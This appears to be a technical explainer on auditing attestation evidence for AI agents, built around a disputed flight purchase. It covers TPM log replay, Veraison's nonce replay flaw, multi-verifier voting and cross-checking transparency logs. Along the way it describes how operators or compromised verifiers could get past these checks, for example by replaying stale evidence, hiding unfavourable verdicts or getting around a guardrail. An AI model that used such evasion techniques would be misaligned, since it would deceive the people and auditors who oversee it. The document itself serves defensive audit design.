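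The third step is harder for an auditor than it was for the verifier, because the auditor did not choose the nonce, and a nonce proves freshness only to the party that chose it. If a compromised verifier supplies both the evidence and the nonce, it can present a matching pair from March as if it were from June. Outside services can narrow down when the evidence was signed. If the machine signs an unpredictable marker that a third party published at 10:00, and an honest log issues a receipt for the evidence at 10:05, the signature must have been made between those times. The measurements may still be older than the signature, as the IETF's *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (2026) points out.

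*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a different kind of audit, but it shows what a bundle that supports these checks could contain. In its scenario, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals and wants to hide the scoring rules from applicants. For each proposal, protected hardware signs a bundle containing the machine's measurement, hashes of the submission, the model's output and a timestamp from an outside authority. Anyone who has the bundle, the list of approved measurements and the manufacturer's certificates can then check the hardware's signature, the measurement, the hashes of the output and submission, and the timestamp.

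Bicakci reports no prototype. The check on the submission also has a weak point, because it compares the hash with the agency's own copy. It would be better for applicants to compare the hash with the file they sent. For the same reason, the user in the flight dispute should keep a copy of the original request.

### Replaying the booking agent's start-up

Many servers store their measurements in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip has registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, which means that the chip combines the old value with a new measurement:

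```
new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ measurement)
```

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. Real values are 64 hexadecimal digits long, so this example uses a toy function that a reader can check by hand:

```
new value = last three digits of (7 × old value + measurement)
```

The toy function offers no security, since anyone could find other measurements that produce the same result. Suppose the agency's server measures its bootloader, its operating system and the booking agent, with the register starting at zero. The auditor has reference values for the approved versions, and also has the event log the agency saved on the day of the purchase.

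| Start-up step | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement in the event log | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 135 | 019 | 135 | 019 |
| Booking agent | 266 | 399 | 903 | 036 |

The auditor computes 7 × 19 + 903 = 1036 for the last line of the event log and keeps the last three digits, 036. The chip's signed evidence also contains 036, so the event log is consistent with what the chip recorded. But the agent's measurement is 903, which doesn't match the auditor's reference value of 266. The verifier approved this evidence, and therefore approved a version of the agent that the auditor's sources don't list.

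The agency can't hide this by editing the event log. If it changes 903 to 266, the replay gives 399, which doesn't match the signed 036. If it swaps the first two entries, the replay gives 402. To make an edited log fit, the agency would need a new signature from the chip over a different register value.

The mismatch doesn't prove an attack on the verifier, because the agency may have installed a legitimate update that the auditor's list doesn't include, or the list may be wrong. The auditor should ask the verifier which reference values and policy it used that day, and where the value 903 came from. If the verifier can show that 903 comes from a release the developer signed before the purchase, the disagreement is probably harmless. If nobody can account for 903, either the reference values were false or the verifier ignored the correct ones.

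Re-appraisal can also show that the verifier wrongly rejected a machine. If the verifier had rejected the user's own agent, but the agent's evidence matched the approved values at every step, the agency could no longer use that verdict to blame the user.

### Where independent reference values come from

The easiest source of reference values is a manifest, a list of approved measurements that the agent's developer signs and publishes. An auditor who downloads it directly can detect a verifier that used a different list. But the manifest doesn't help if an attacker controls the developer's signing key or if the developer is dishonest. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues name manufacturers, distributors and device owners as sources of reference values. In the flight dispute, the booking agency owns the device and may have written the agent, so the manifest could come from the company under audit.

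Bicakci sees the same conflict of interest in grant evaluation and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to keep the list. In the proposed design, the agency signs the list when it adopts a policy and registers it in a transparency log. This stops the agency from quietly changing the list after a complaint, but doesn't prevent a bad entry at the start.

An auditor with access to the source code can avoid relying on the list by building the program and measuring the result. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. The compiler may insert the current time or a folder name, or the files may enter the program in a different order. Even one changed bit gives a different hash, so the auditor could not tell these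 harmless differences from tampering. Developers make builds reproducible by using fixed versions of their tools and removing these variations.

Reproducible builds also let several organisations each rebuild the agent from source and publish the hash they get. An auditor can then compare those hashes without owning a build system. Volunteers have done this for years with packages from Debian, a free operating system. This is harder with a private booking agent, because the agency would have to show its code to the rebuilders, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

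Where copies of a reference value came from matters more than how many there are. An auditor might find the same value on the developer's site, in a public registry and in a second verifier's database. If the registry and the database both copied it from the developer, one false manifest puts the same wrong value in all three. Separate rebuilds are better evidence, but if every rebuilder downloads the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same altered program and agree on its hash.

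A rebuild also shows only that a program matches its source code. If the agency wrote the preference for expensive fares into the source, every correct rebuild will contain it, so somebody still has to read the code.

Rebuilding isn't a practical way to check the language model inside the agent, because retraining a large model is very expensive and would not normally produce identical weights. An auditor can hash a copy of the weights and compare the result with the provider's published hash, but this check again relies on reference values from one vendor.

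### A measurement that users can compute themselves

An operator can avoid disclosing a whole agent by publishing only its guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break a rule. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. The booking agency might publish a guardrail that blocks any fare above the customer's limit.

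The guardrail sits inside an open-source wrapper, which runs in protected hardware and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it. For each request, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the request and the response. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature and the hash. This check needs no verifier service and takes about 5 milliseconds.

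Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The check caught all 210 changes. This confirms that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but the trials did not include attacks on the hardware or attempts to get around the guardrail.

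| Task | Ordinary server | Protected hardware | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response, content-safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response, fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document adds about 100 milliseconds. The paper reports an average overhead of 34%, which matches the first two rows, but all four rows average about 30%. A customer waiting for a flight booking would hardly notice the delay. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8, mainly because the protected area has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory.

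The proof covers less than a user might assume. The content-safety guardrail found only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a developer who can read its code can look for ways to get around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the proof as evidence of safety. The measurement also excludes the private agent, so the proof remains valid even if the agency's secret instructions are to choose the most expensive fare below the limit. The wrapper must also have no flaw that lets the agent escape it.

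Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. In the tests, the agent's model and the content-safety model ran on outside services, so the measurement covered the code that called them but not the models.

### Tying the purchase record to the machine

The agency could run the approved agent and still rewrite its record of the purchase afterwards. To expose this, the machine's evidence has to cover the record as well as the software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes an "action evidence package", a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The TPM signs a hash of the outcome and a fresh nonce together with its measurements. Sokolov calls the method standard and says only its combination with agent records is new.

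An auditor then gives a two-part verdict. The auditor uses the record to judge whether the action is Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate, and the machine's evidence to judge whether the platform is Attested, Contested (the measurements don't match) or Expired (the evidence or something supporting it is out of date). If the user approved the ticket but the server ran altered software, the verdict is "Authorised, Contested", although an auditor who read only the record would have found nothing wrong.

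Sokolov tried four cases on a software imitation of a TPM:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected measurements, fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different measurement in place of the model's | Contested |
| The first case's evidence, sent again under a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome, presented with the first case's evidence | Rejected |

The experiment shows that the calculation works, but it used no real chip, so it doesn't show how well real hardware protects the key. A short script stood in for a full verifier, the record was invented, and the "model" was a placeholder hash. All the cases used an authorised action, so six of the nine possible verdicts went untested.

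A later experiment put the hash of the outcome in one of the TPM's registers, and the verifier compared that register with a reference value that already included the hash. For a real purchase, nobody can publish such a value in advance, because nobody knows which ticket the agent will buy.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an individual IETF draft last revised on 31 August, solves this by replaying the event log. The reference value covers the approved state before the purchase. The machine then extends a register with the hash of the record, and the verifier repeats that step. In the toy example, the approved state is 399 and the record of the business-class ticket has the hash 58. The register becomes 851, the last three digits of 7 × 399 + 58 = 2851. If the agency later rewrites the record to say "cheapest fare" and the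 new hash is 74, the replay gives 867, which does not match the 851 that the chip signed.

The draft also puts a hash of the nonce and the record into the signed part of the evidence, so the agency can't attach an old record to a new signature. Both protections start when the machine records the purchase, so if the agency's software writes a false record, the chip still signs its hash. Sokolov writes that the combination "relocates" trust, and that the truth of the record still depends on the program that wrote it.

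### The old evidence that Veraison accepted

The later experiment replaced the script with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) again used an imitation TPM. Three registers held measurements of sample firmware, a bootloader and an operating-system core, and the fourth held the hash of an agent's outcome. Sokolov published the inputs so others could repeat the calculation. The combined hash of the approved registers began "er5PQ51V". When the fourth register held the hash of a different outcome, the combined hash began "cQhf0Uza".

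Veraison returned "affirming" for the approved state. It returned "contraindicated", its unfavourable verdict, for the changed outcome and for evidence with one altered byte. Two verdicts can still be hard to compare. For the changed outcome, one detailed score was in the "warning" range, but the overall verdict was "contraindicated". Sokolov left this inconsistency for Veraison's maintainers to explain.

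The important failure was that Veraison accepted old evidence. Veraison issued a new nonce for each session, and the TPM signed the nonce it received, but Veraison's code for this type of evidence never compared the two. Suppose the agency saves valid evidence on Monday, installs an altered agent on Tuesday and sends Monday's evidence on Thursday. The signature is valid and the measurements match, so Veraison approves the server. It also copies Thursday's nonce into the verdict, which makes the check look complete.

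An auditor with only the verdict would see Thursday's nonce and suspect nothing, but checking the evidence as well would reveal Monday's nonce inside the signed data. Sokolov's study therefore supports re-appraisal even when nobody has attacked the verifier. It did not test a dishonest verifier, which its threat model excludes.

Sokolov read the code for five evidence types and found the error in both TPM types, which do not compare the nonces. The other three, all for other kinds of hardware, do compare them. Sokolov ran the attack on only one of the TPM types, tpm-enacttrust.

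The fix adds one line that passes the signed nonce to Veraison's policy system, and a short policy that rejects the evidence if that nonce differs from the session's. The policy must also convert between two text encodings, or it would reject fresh evidence by mistake. With the fix, Veraison approved the evidence in its original session and rejected an identical copy in a new one.

Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor submitted a change that covers the first part and adds tests for repeated evidence, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy, so operators who want the protection can't rely on this change alone.

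Keylime, another open-source attestation system, had an error similar to Veraison's. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420* describes how Keylime's verifier used a fixed nonce in one mode, so an attacker could stockpile valid evidence and use it after tampering with the machine.

In the study, Sokolov confirmed Veraison's favourable verdict with a separate program that checked the signature and the measurements. Veraison had made the same two checks, so the program would have accepted Monday's evidence as well. Auditors who write their own checks should work from a list of what the evidence has to prove, because a program that only repeats the verifier's checks will miss the same problems.

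### Endorsements and old evidence

The signature check in the second step relies on the manufacturer's endorsement of the signing key. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) describes endorsements and reference values as inputs that a verifier typically uses. This wording allows for a verifier that skips them, so an auditor should ask which endorsements the verifier checked.

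Independent endorsements are harder to get than independent reference values. Anyone with the source code can rebuild a program, but only the manufacturer knows which keys it put into its chips, so a second company that repeats the manufacturer's statement adds little. Others can vouch for different facts. A laboratory can test the chip's design, and a data centre can confirm that the device with that key is in its building. For the key itself, the auditor can at least get the manufacturer's certificates and its list of revoked keys without going through the verifier or the agency.

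Suppose the agent bought the ticket in June, the manufacturer revoked the server's key in October, and the audit takes place in December. The auditor judges whether the verifier did its job by what it could have known in June, but uses everything the auditor knows in December, including the revocation, to judge whether the agency's server really ran the approved software.

| What the auditor learns | Was the verifier's approval reasonable in June? | Can the auditor rely on the evidence in December? |
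|---|---|---|
| The key's certificate expired in September | Yes | Yes, with proof that the evidence existed before then |
| A thief copied the key in August | Yes | Yes, with proof that the evidence existed before August |
| The chip always had a flaw that allowed forgery, and researchers disclosed it in October | Yes | Only with other support, because the agency might have known of the flaw in June |
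| The manufacturer had already revoked the key in May because of a theft | No, if the list was available | No, unless other evidence supports it |

In the first two cases the proof has to come from outside the device, for example from a log receipt or a timestamping service, because whoever stole the device's key can sign any date. The auditor also needs to know when the theft happened, which may be well before the revocation. The standard format for certificate revocation lists has an optional field for this date. If the manufacturer leaves it blank, the auditor has to choose between rejecting evidence that may be sound and accepting evidence that may be forged.

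Sokolov's vocabulary labels old evidence, lapsed endorsements and lapsed keys all as "Expired", and the experiment tested only old evidence. That label is too broad for a dispute, because the user may lose a refund when a certificate reaches its normal end date. Sokolov's more precise IETF draft separates the freshness of the evidence from whether a result still applies, and notes that an old record can remain cryptographically valid without authorising anyone to repeat the action.

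The agency or the verifier should save the reference values, the policy and the revocation list as they stood on the day of the purchase, so that an auditor can answer both questions. Without those copies, an auditor in December can apply what is known by then but can't tell whether the verifier made a mistake in June.

### What a re-check leaves open

Every step of the re-check can succeed even if the agent bought a business-class ticket for a user who asked for a cheap flight. The key can be genuine and the evidence fresh, the software can match three separate rebuilds, and the record can be unchanged since the chip signed its hash. The approved agent may have misunderstood "cheap", or the agency may have given it bad instructions after start-up in a file that the re-check doesn't cover because nobody measured it.

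Running the agent again may not settle the matter either, because the same request can lead to a different ticket. Sokolov explains that an exact repeat would require the model's settings, the state of its random-number generator and a fixed way of doing the arithmetic. The arithmetic matters because parallel processors can round numbers differently between runs. The evidence can link this purchase to that machine without showing that the model would always make the same purchase when given the same request.

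The record may also be incomplete. If the approved agent never records the call in which it dropped the word "cheap", the evidence will still match at every step. To find the missing call, the auditor needs a record from someone who received it, such as the airline.

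## Asking several verifiers and combining their verdicts

Many relying parties lack the skill and time for re-appraisal. They could instead ask several verifiers about the same machine and compare the verdicts. An auditor could do the same to check a verifier it has no reason to trust.

Engineers use "multiple verifiers" for two designs. In the redundant design, every verifier judges the same evidence, so honest verifiers can outvote a compromised one. In the divided design, each verifier judges one component, such as the processor, the graphics processor (GPU) or the workload, meaning the program that runs on them. If three verifiers approve the booking agency's server, all three have vouched for the booking agent in the redundant design, but perhaps only one has in the divided design, where the other two vouched for chips.

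*Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod et al., 2024) mentions both uses but mainly develops the redundant one. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang et al., 2026) covers the divided one. Birkholz co-wrote both drafts and the agent-audit architecture.

### One piece of evidence, several verdicts

In the redundant design, the relying party runs the procedure:

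1. It picks a nonce and sends it to the machine.
2. The machine signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns this evidence.
3. The relying party forwards the same evidence to every verifier on its list.
4. Each verifier appraises the evidence and returns a signed result.
5. The relying party combines the results.

Zhang and colleagues don't specify a rule for combining the verdicts, but they suggest a majority vote if the verifiers are supposed to follow the same standard.

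Using one nonce for all the verifiers saves work, because the machine does not have to produce separate evidence for each. Producing separate evidence could be prohibitive in a data centre, where hundreds of processors may check one another. The relying party can also check for itself that the evidence contains the nonce it chose. That check would have exposed the old evidence that Veraison accepted in Sokolov's test.

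For an audit, the airline or the user's agent would have to act as the relying party on the day of the purchase and keep the evidence, the nonce and every verdict. An auditor who finds only the evidence can still send it to other verifiers in December. But a verifier that requires its own fresh nonce will reject evidence from June, so the auditor needs verifiers that will evaluate old evidence.

### How many compromised verifiers it takes

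Suppose a relying party asks n verifiers and accepts the machine if at least k approve. An attacker who controls k verifiers can force acceptance. To block acceptance, the attacker must stop n − k + 1 verifiers from approving, so that only k − 1 still can. Taking verifiers offline achieves this as well as making them lie.

| Rule | Compromised verifiers that can force acceptance | Hostile or silent verifiers that can block it |
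|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 |

In every row the two numbers add up to n + 1. With a fixed number of verifiers, a relying party can therefore make forced acceptance harder only by making blocking easier. Moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 makes both attacks harder, but the relying party has to pay for two more verifiers.

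Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any given verifier, independently of the others. The chance of controlling at least two out of three is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. For at least three out of five, it is about 0.1%. These figures are too low if the verifiers share software or reference values.

They also assume that the honest verifiers make no mistakes. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one compromised verifier is enough to cause a false approval if an honest one wrongly approves the same evidence.

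Missing the threshold doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the machine. If one verifier approves, one rejects and one never answers, neither verdict has the two votes it needs. An airline deciding whether to accept an agent's request would probably refuse, but an auditor can record the case as undecided and ask the verifier that didn't answer again.

### Showing only the favourable verdict

The threshold protects a relying party only if that party knows how many verifiers the machine's owner asked. The relying party may not know this in the passport model, where the machine collects its own results and passes them on. Zhang and colleagues describe a machine that gets an approval from one verifier and a rejection from another, and forwards only the approval. Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2024) write in their slides for a September 2024 meeting, which are also titled *Handling multiple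 verifiers in RATS architecture*, that the attester (the machine) "can cheat by dropping attestation results that it does not like".

Seeking out a favorable verdict works better the more verifiers the agency can choose from. Suppose each honest verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the agency's altered agent. If the agency asks 20 verifiers and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agency can file that approval and discard the other verdicts. Requiring two approvals lowers the agency's chance of success to about 26%, which is still far too high.

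The remedy is to fix the list of verifiers in advance. If the parties name three verifiers before the purchase and require two approvals, hiding one rejection doesn't change the outcome, because two approvals are enough anyway. The auditor would still want to investigate that rejection, and should therefore ask each verifier on the list directly what verdict it returned for that nonce, and never count a missing verdict as an approval.

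The auditor must also check that all the verdicts are about the same evidence. In the slides' example of the cheating attester, the machine sends separate evidence to each verifier, so an agency could show one verifier the approved software and another the altered version. The auditor would detect this by comparing the nonce and a hash of the evidence across the verdicts.

Relying parties can be selective too. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the background-check model, a relying party can alternate between verifiers that disagree, so the outcome may depend on which one it picks. For example, the airline's auditor could pick a verifier that usually rejects the agency's machines. A list of verifiers that all parties accepted before the dispute also prevents this.

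### Why honest verifiers disagree

Suppose the developer of the booking agent releases a new version on Wednesday, and the agency installs it the same day. One verifier adds the new version's measurement to its reference values immediately, and another adds it on Friday. When the agent buys the ticket on Thursday, the first verifier approves the server and the second rejects it, although neither verifier is compromised.

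Zhang and colleagues list delayed updates in their slides as one cause of disagreement between verifiers. Verifiers may also hold different endorsements, for instance if only one has downloaded the manufacturer's latest list of revoked keys, or one may apply a stricter policy than the other.

To tell these cases from a compromise, an auditor can get each verifier's inputs, as in a re-appraisal, and compare them.

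| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The verifiers judged different evidence | The verdicts don't conflict, and the auditor should ask who sent the different evidence |
| The verifier that rejected the server lacked a release that the developer had signed before the purchase | Delayed update |
| Each verdict follows from a policy that the verifier published before the purchase | The verifiers differ in strictness |
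| A verifier approved a measurement that nobody can trace to a release | A false reference value, from an attack or a mistake |
| A verdict contradicts the verifier's own reference values and policy | A bug or a compromise |

For the last row, the auditor can run a clean copy of the verifier's software on the same evidence and inputs. If the copy gives the same wrong verdict, the software probably has a bug. If it gives the right verdict, somebody may have interfered with the service.

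A compromised verifier can also falsely claim that its update was late. The auditor can check this claim only if the verifier's old reference values and policies have dates that it couldn't have changed afterwards, for example because it registered them in a transparency log.

Some apparent disagreements come from the way verifiers express their results. Zhang and colleagues treat two results as the same if their content matches, even if the formats differ. But a single result can contain detailed scores that don't match its overall verdict, as Veraison's did in Sokolov's test. A relying party has to decide beforehand whether to count the detailed scores or the overall verdict as the vote.

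### Who chooses the verifiers?

Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical for every relying party to maintain its own list of verifiers as networks change, so they add a service called the verifier manager. The relying party sends the manager a short list of "seed" verifiers that it already trusts. The manager keeps a database that groups verifiers that should give the same results for the same evidence. It compares the seed list with this database and sends back a list of recommended verifiers. In the first version of the draft, from July 2024 (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), the manager chooses the group whose behaviour is closest to that of most of the seeds.

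The October version adds a penalty for verifiers when a few of them disagree with the rest. The relying party can report those few, and the manager then lowers their reputation and recommends them less often. Zhang and colleagues expect this to punish misbehaving verifiers in the long run, but they leave the details of the reputation scheme out of scope.

This penalty may fall on a verifier that was right to dissent. Suppose the manufacturer revoked the server's key in May, and only one of three verifiers has noticed by June. That verifier rejects the server, loses the vote and drops in the manager's ranking. A verifier that wants business would learn to copy the others, and the relying party would lose the independent judgement it was paying for. It would be better to investigate a disagreement before penalising anyone for it.

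Reputation is also a weak defence against an attacker who needs to cheat only once. A verifier can agree with the majority for a year, earn a high ranking and then approve the agency's altered server.

The manager can become the single point of trust that the design was meant to remove. An attacker who controls the manager can make it recommend five verifiers that the attacker also controls, and so decide the vote. A relying party can limit this risk by giving its seeds most of the votes. Under a 3-of-5 rule with three seeds and two recommended verifiers, a corrupt manager controls two votes, so it can't force acceptance, or block it if all three seeds approve. With two seeds and three recommended verifiers, it could force or block acceptance. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss such attacks, and the security section of their draft reads only "TBD".

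An auditor hardly needs a manager. It deals with a few disputed purchases and can choose three or five verifiers by hand.

### Dividing a machine among verifiers

Deshpande and colleagues use several verifiers for a different reason, because one may not be able to judge a whole machine. A server may contain processors, GPUs and other chips from several manufacturers, and its owner may add new types at any time. A single verifier would need reference values and endorsements for all of them. Some manufacturers don't want to reveal their reference values to an outside verifier, and some verifiers' owners want to keep their policies private. The paper doesn't give the risk of a compromised verifier as a reason for using several.

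They describe three ways to organise the work:

- In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier receives the evidence for the whole machine, splits it up and sends each part to the verifier for that component. It then combines the partial results into one and may apply a policy of its own.
- In the cascaded pattern, the first verifier judges the part it understands, then forwards all the evidence and its partial result to the next. The last verifier combines the results and sends them back along the chain.
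- The hybrid pattern joins the two. For example, the second verifier in a chain might act as the lead for the remaining ones.

All three patterns rely on the verifiers trusting one another. The lead verifier and the component verifiers fully trust each other, as do neighbours in a chain. In the cascaded pattern, the relying party must also trust every verifier, because it may get its result from any of them.

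Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised lead verifier could approve malicious machines or combine the results wrongly, and they call the lead verifier "a single point of failure from a trust perspective". They propose hardening it, protecting its keys and making its operation auditable. These measures make a compromise less likely, but the relying party still depends on one service. They also say that a cascade is only as strong as its weakest link.

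An auditor can reduce this dependence by asking for the partial results. In the hierarchical pattern, each component verifier must sign its own result. If the lead verifier turned the workload verifier's rejection into an overall approval, the auditor could tell from the signed rejection.

The lead verifier can still deceive the component verifiers about the evidence. Some components don't sign their own measurements, so the lead verifier signs them before sending them on. This stops an outsider from altering the measurements in transit, but a compromised lead verifier could replace the booking agent's measurement with the approved one and sign that, and even an uncompromised workload verifier would approve it. The auditor should therefore also check the machine's signature on the original evidence and compare that evidence with what the workload verifier received.

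The patterns also leave the check for old evidence to one verifier, either the lead or the first in the chain. If that verifier had Veraison's error, it could pass Monday's evidence to all the others. Deshpande and colleagues require the verifiers to pass on the nonce with the evidence and results, so the final result can be compared with the original challenge.

### The dispute over the divided design

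The most detailed criticism of this design is in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, where Sardar (2026) writes that "if one of the Verifiers breaks, it breaks the whole system". He wants the working group to acknowledge that using several verifiers enlarges the relying party's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for its decision to be sound. Deshpande and colleagues concede only that coordination between verifiers "may increase the attack surface". They recommend that verifiers attest to each other before exchanging messages, and Sardar asks who would verify that attestation.

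In April, while the group was debating whether to adopt the draft, Sardar (2026) wrote on its mailing list that the relying party now has to trust all the verifiers. Fontaine (2026) agreed the same day, arguing that trust isn't additive across verifiers and that one compromised verifier can compromise the final decision.

When each of three verifiers checks a different component, an attacker with an independent 5% chance of controlling each one has about a 14% chance of controlling at least one (1 − 0.95³). But a compromised verifier can give a false verdict only on its own component. A compromised GPU verifier can approve a tampered GPU, but it can't directly approve an altered booking agent. A compromised platform verifier is more dangerous because it checks the protected hardware beneath the agent. If it approves tampered hardware, that hardware may report a false measurement of the agent.

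Fontaine's argument doesn't apply to the redundant design. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one compromised verifier can't decide the outcome unless another verifier also fails. Fontaine writes of "each additional independent verifier" without distinguishing this design from others, and a reader who sees only the phrase "multiple verifiers" could wrongly conclude that a vote among them makes matters worse.

Ritz (2026) defends the divided design in a message to the same list. A single verifier often already contains complex parts that the relying party has to trust without seeing. Dividing the work makes these parts visible, so a relying party can examine and limit each one. Ritz asks the critics for a specific example in which the division itself breaks a security guarantee.

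Ritz is right that a single verifier isn't necessarily simpler, since it too depends on the GPU maker's reference values. But an auditor who can obtain those values can repeat the appraisal, while one who receives only the GPU maker's verdict has to accept it or find another source. Deshpande and colleagues want to let manufacturers keep reference values and policies private, so their design can make the verifiers more visible but their verdicts harder to check. Sardar also objects to this secrecy because it requires blind trust in the vendors.

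The two sides also disagree about privacy. In the April debate, Deshpande (2026) defended the draft's claim that a careful design reduces the risk of profiling because no single verifier sees all the evidence. Thomas Fossati suggested hiding the component evidence from the lead verifier, but Sardar replied that the draft contained no mechanism for this. The May version recommends encrypting sensitive evidence so that only the intended verifier can read it, but doesn't specify how. In the redundant design, every verifier sees all the evidence, so the agency would reveal its server's configuration to three or five companies instead of one.

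### Matching the design to the problem

| Problem | Redundant design | Divided design |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier approves bad evidence | The others can outvote it | No protection for the component it judges |
| One verifier rejects good evidence or goes offline | The others can still reach the threshold | It can block approval of the whole machine |
| A false reference value | Helps only if the other verifiers got their values elsewhere | No protection for that component |
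| No verifier can judge the whole machine | No help | Solves it |
| A manufacturer won't share its reference values | No help | Solves it, but makes re-appraisal harder |

An auditor who fears a compromised verifier therefore needs the redundant design, but the IETF is working on the divided one. Zhang and colleagues' draft on the redundant design expired in April 2025. The working group adopted the draft on the divided design. The IETF's page for that draft shows the version that Deshpande and colleagues published on 5 May 2026, which reached its expiry date on 6 November. No later version appears to have replaced it.

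The two designs can be combined by having several verifiers vote on each component. If three components each need approval from two of three verifiers, the chance that an attacker controls the vote on at least one component is about 2%, compared with 14% when each has a single verifier. This takes nine verdicts instead of three and assumes that three verifiers can judge each component. If a GPU maker keeps its reference values secret, only its own verifier can judge the GPU.

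A vote is better suited to the booking agent. If the agency shows the agent's source code to three verifiers, each can rebuild the program without relying on anyone else's reference value. A vote would also help most here, because the workload's verifier may belong to the agency or to the developer it hired.

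## Registering records in several logs and comparing them

Several honest verifiers can outvote a compromised one, but that doesn't help if the only log drops the booking agency's record or gives it a false date. The equivalent protection against a compromised log is to register each consequential record, such as an approval, a delegation or a purchase, in several logs run by different organisations, as Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend.

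Each extra log requires another contract and lets another company see from the registrations when the agent was busy. Emirdag's numbering rule still works, because every log receives every record and an honest log has no gaps in its numbering.

### Four meanings of "mutual consistency"

The mutual consistency that Kühlewind and Birkholz ask for could mean any of four checks. Each catches a different compromise.

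| Check | What the auditor compares | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: each log only adds entries | Tree heads from one log at different times | An operator who rewrites or removes an old entry | A record that never entered the log |
| Single history: each log shows everyone the same entries | Tree heads from one log that different auditors hold | A split view | A false history that everyone sees |
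| Same records: the logs hold the same set | Entries in different logs | A log that omits a record the others hold | An omission by every log |
| Timing: times and order agree within a tolerance | The time and position of a record in each log | A log that delays or backdates a record | A false time in every log |

The growth and single-history checks examine one log at a time, so they are worth doing even if the agency uses only one log. For the single-history check, auditors have to compare the tree heads they hold, directly or with the help of witnesses, who are independent parties that sign tree heads. Only the same-records and timing checks are "mutual" in the usual sense of comparing one log with another.

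An auditor has to compare the records themselves rather than the logs' root hashes. The root hashes would differ even if every log were honest, because each log also holds other customers' records and adds records in its own order.

### The comparison as an algorithm

```
The auditor starts with
   a list of m logs
   the last tree head saved from each log
   the receipts that the parties have kept
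   D, the longest time a log may take to register a record
   T, the largest acceptable difference between times

For each log, the auditor fetches the current tree head, checks its signature, and verifies a consistency proof from the saved tree head. If the proof fails, the auditor reports REWRITTEN. The auditor then compares tree heads with other auditors of the same log and reports SPLIT VIEW if no consistency proof joins them. Next, the auditor downloads the entries, rebuilds the root hash, and reports BAD ENTRIES if it differs from the one in the tree head. The auditor also looks for the record that each receipt covers and reports BROKEN RECEIPT if the record is absent after time D. Finally, the auditor compares each entry's time with those of its neighbours and reports ORDER if it is out of line by more than T.

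Across all logs:
   7. Hash every record about this agent and list all the
      hashes that appear in at least one log (the union).
   8. For each hash that a log lacks:
         if the record is younger than D, report PENDING;
         otherwise, report MISSING.
   9. For each hash that appears in several logs:
         if the times differ by more than T, report TIME.
  10. Save the tree heads for the next comparison.
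```

The auditor needs an authenticated connection to each log. Without one, an attacker on the network could replay an old answer from an honest log, and the auditor would then blame the log for lacking a newer record. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) describe this problem in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, a formal analysis of the logs that record web certificates.

Step 4 takes the most work. An auditor can use an inclusion proof to confirm a record it already knows about, but it has to read the log's entries to discover a record that nobody has mentioned. Rebuilding the root shows that the operator has handed over every entry the tree head covers.

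Matching records by hash in step 7 only works if every log received identical data. The auditor should hash the record itself and leave out anything a log adds, such as its own timestamp. Some signature methods also give a different result each time, so an agency that signs separately for each log produces three different files. Researchers who study web certificates have a similar problem, because a log may hold the preliminary version of a certificate, the final version or both, and the two versions have different hashes. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) therefore matched certificates by issuer, serial number and validity dates in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*.

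The delay D depends on how the logs work. A traditional certificate log has a set period, typically 24 hours, to add an entry. Newer logs respond to a submission only after adding it to the tree. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that runs its own logs, says this removes the delay but makes responses slightly slower. For agent records, the auditor must also allow for agents that lose their network connection. Setting D too short causes false alarms, while setting it too long gives a dishonest operator more time to hold a record back and see whether anyone complains.

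### Three logs and one missing record

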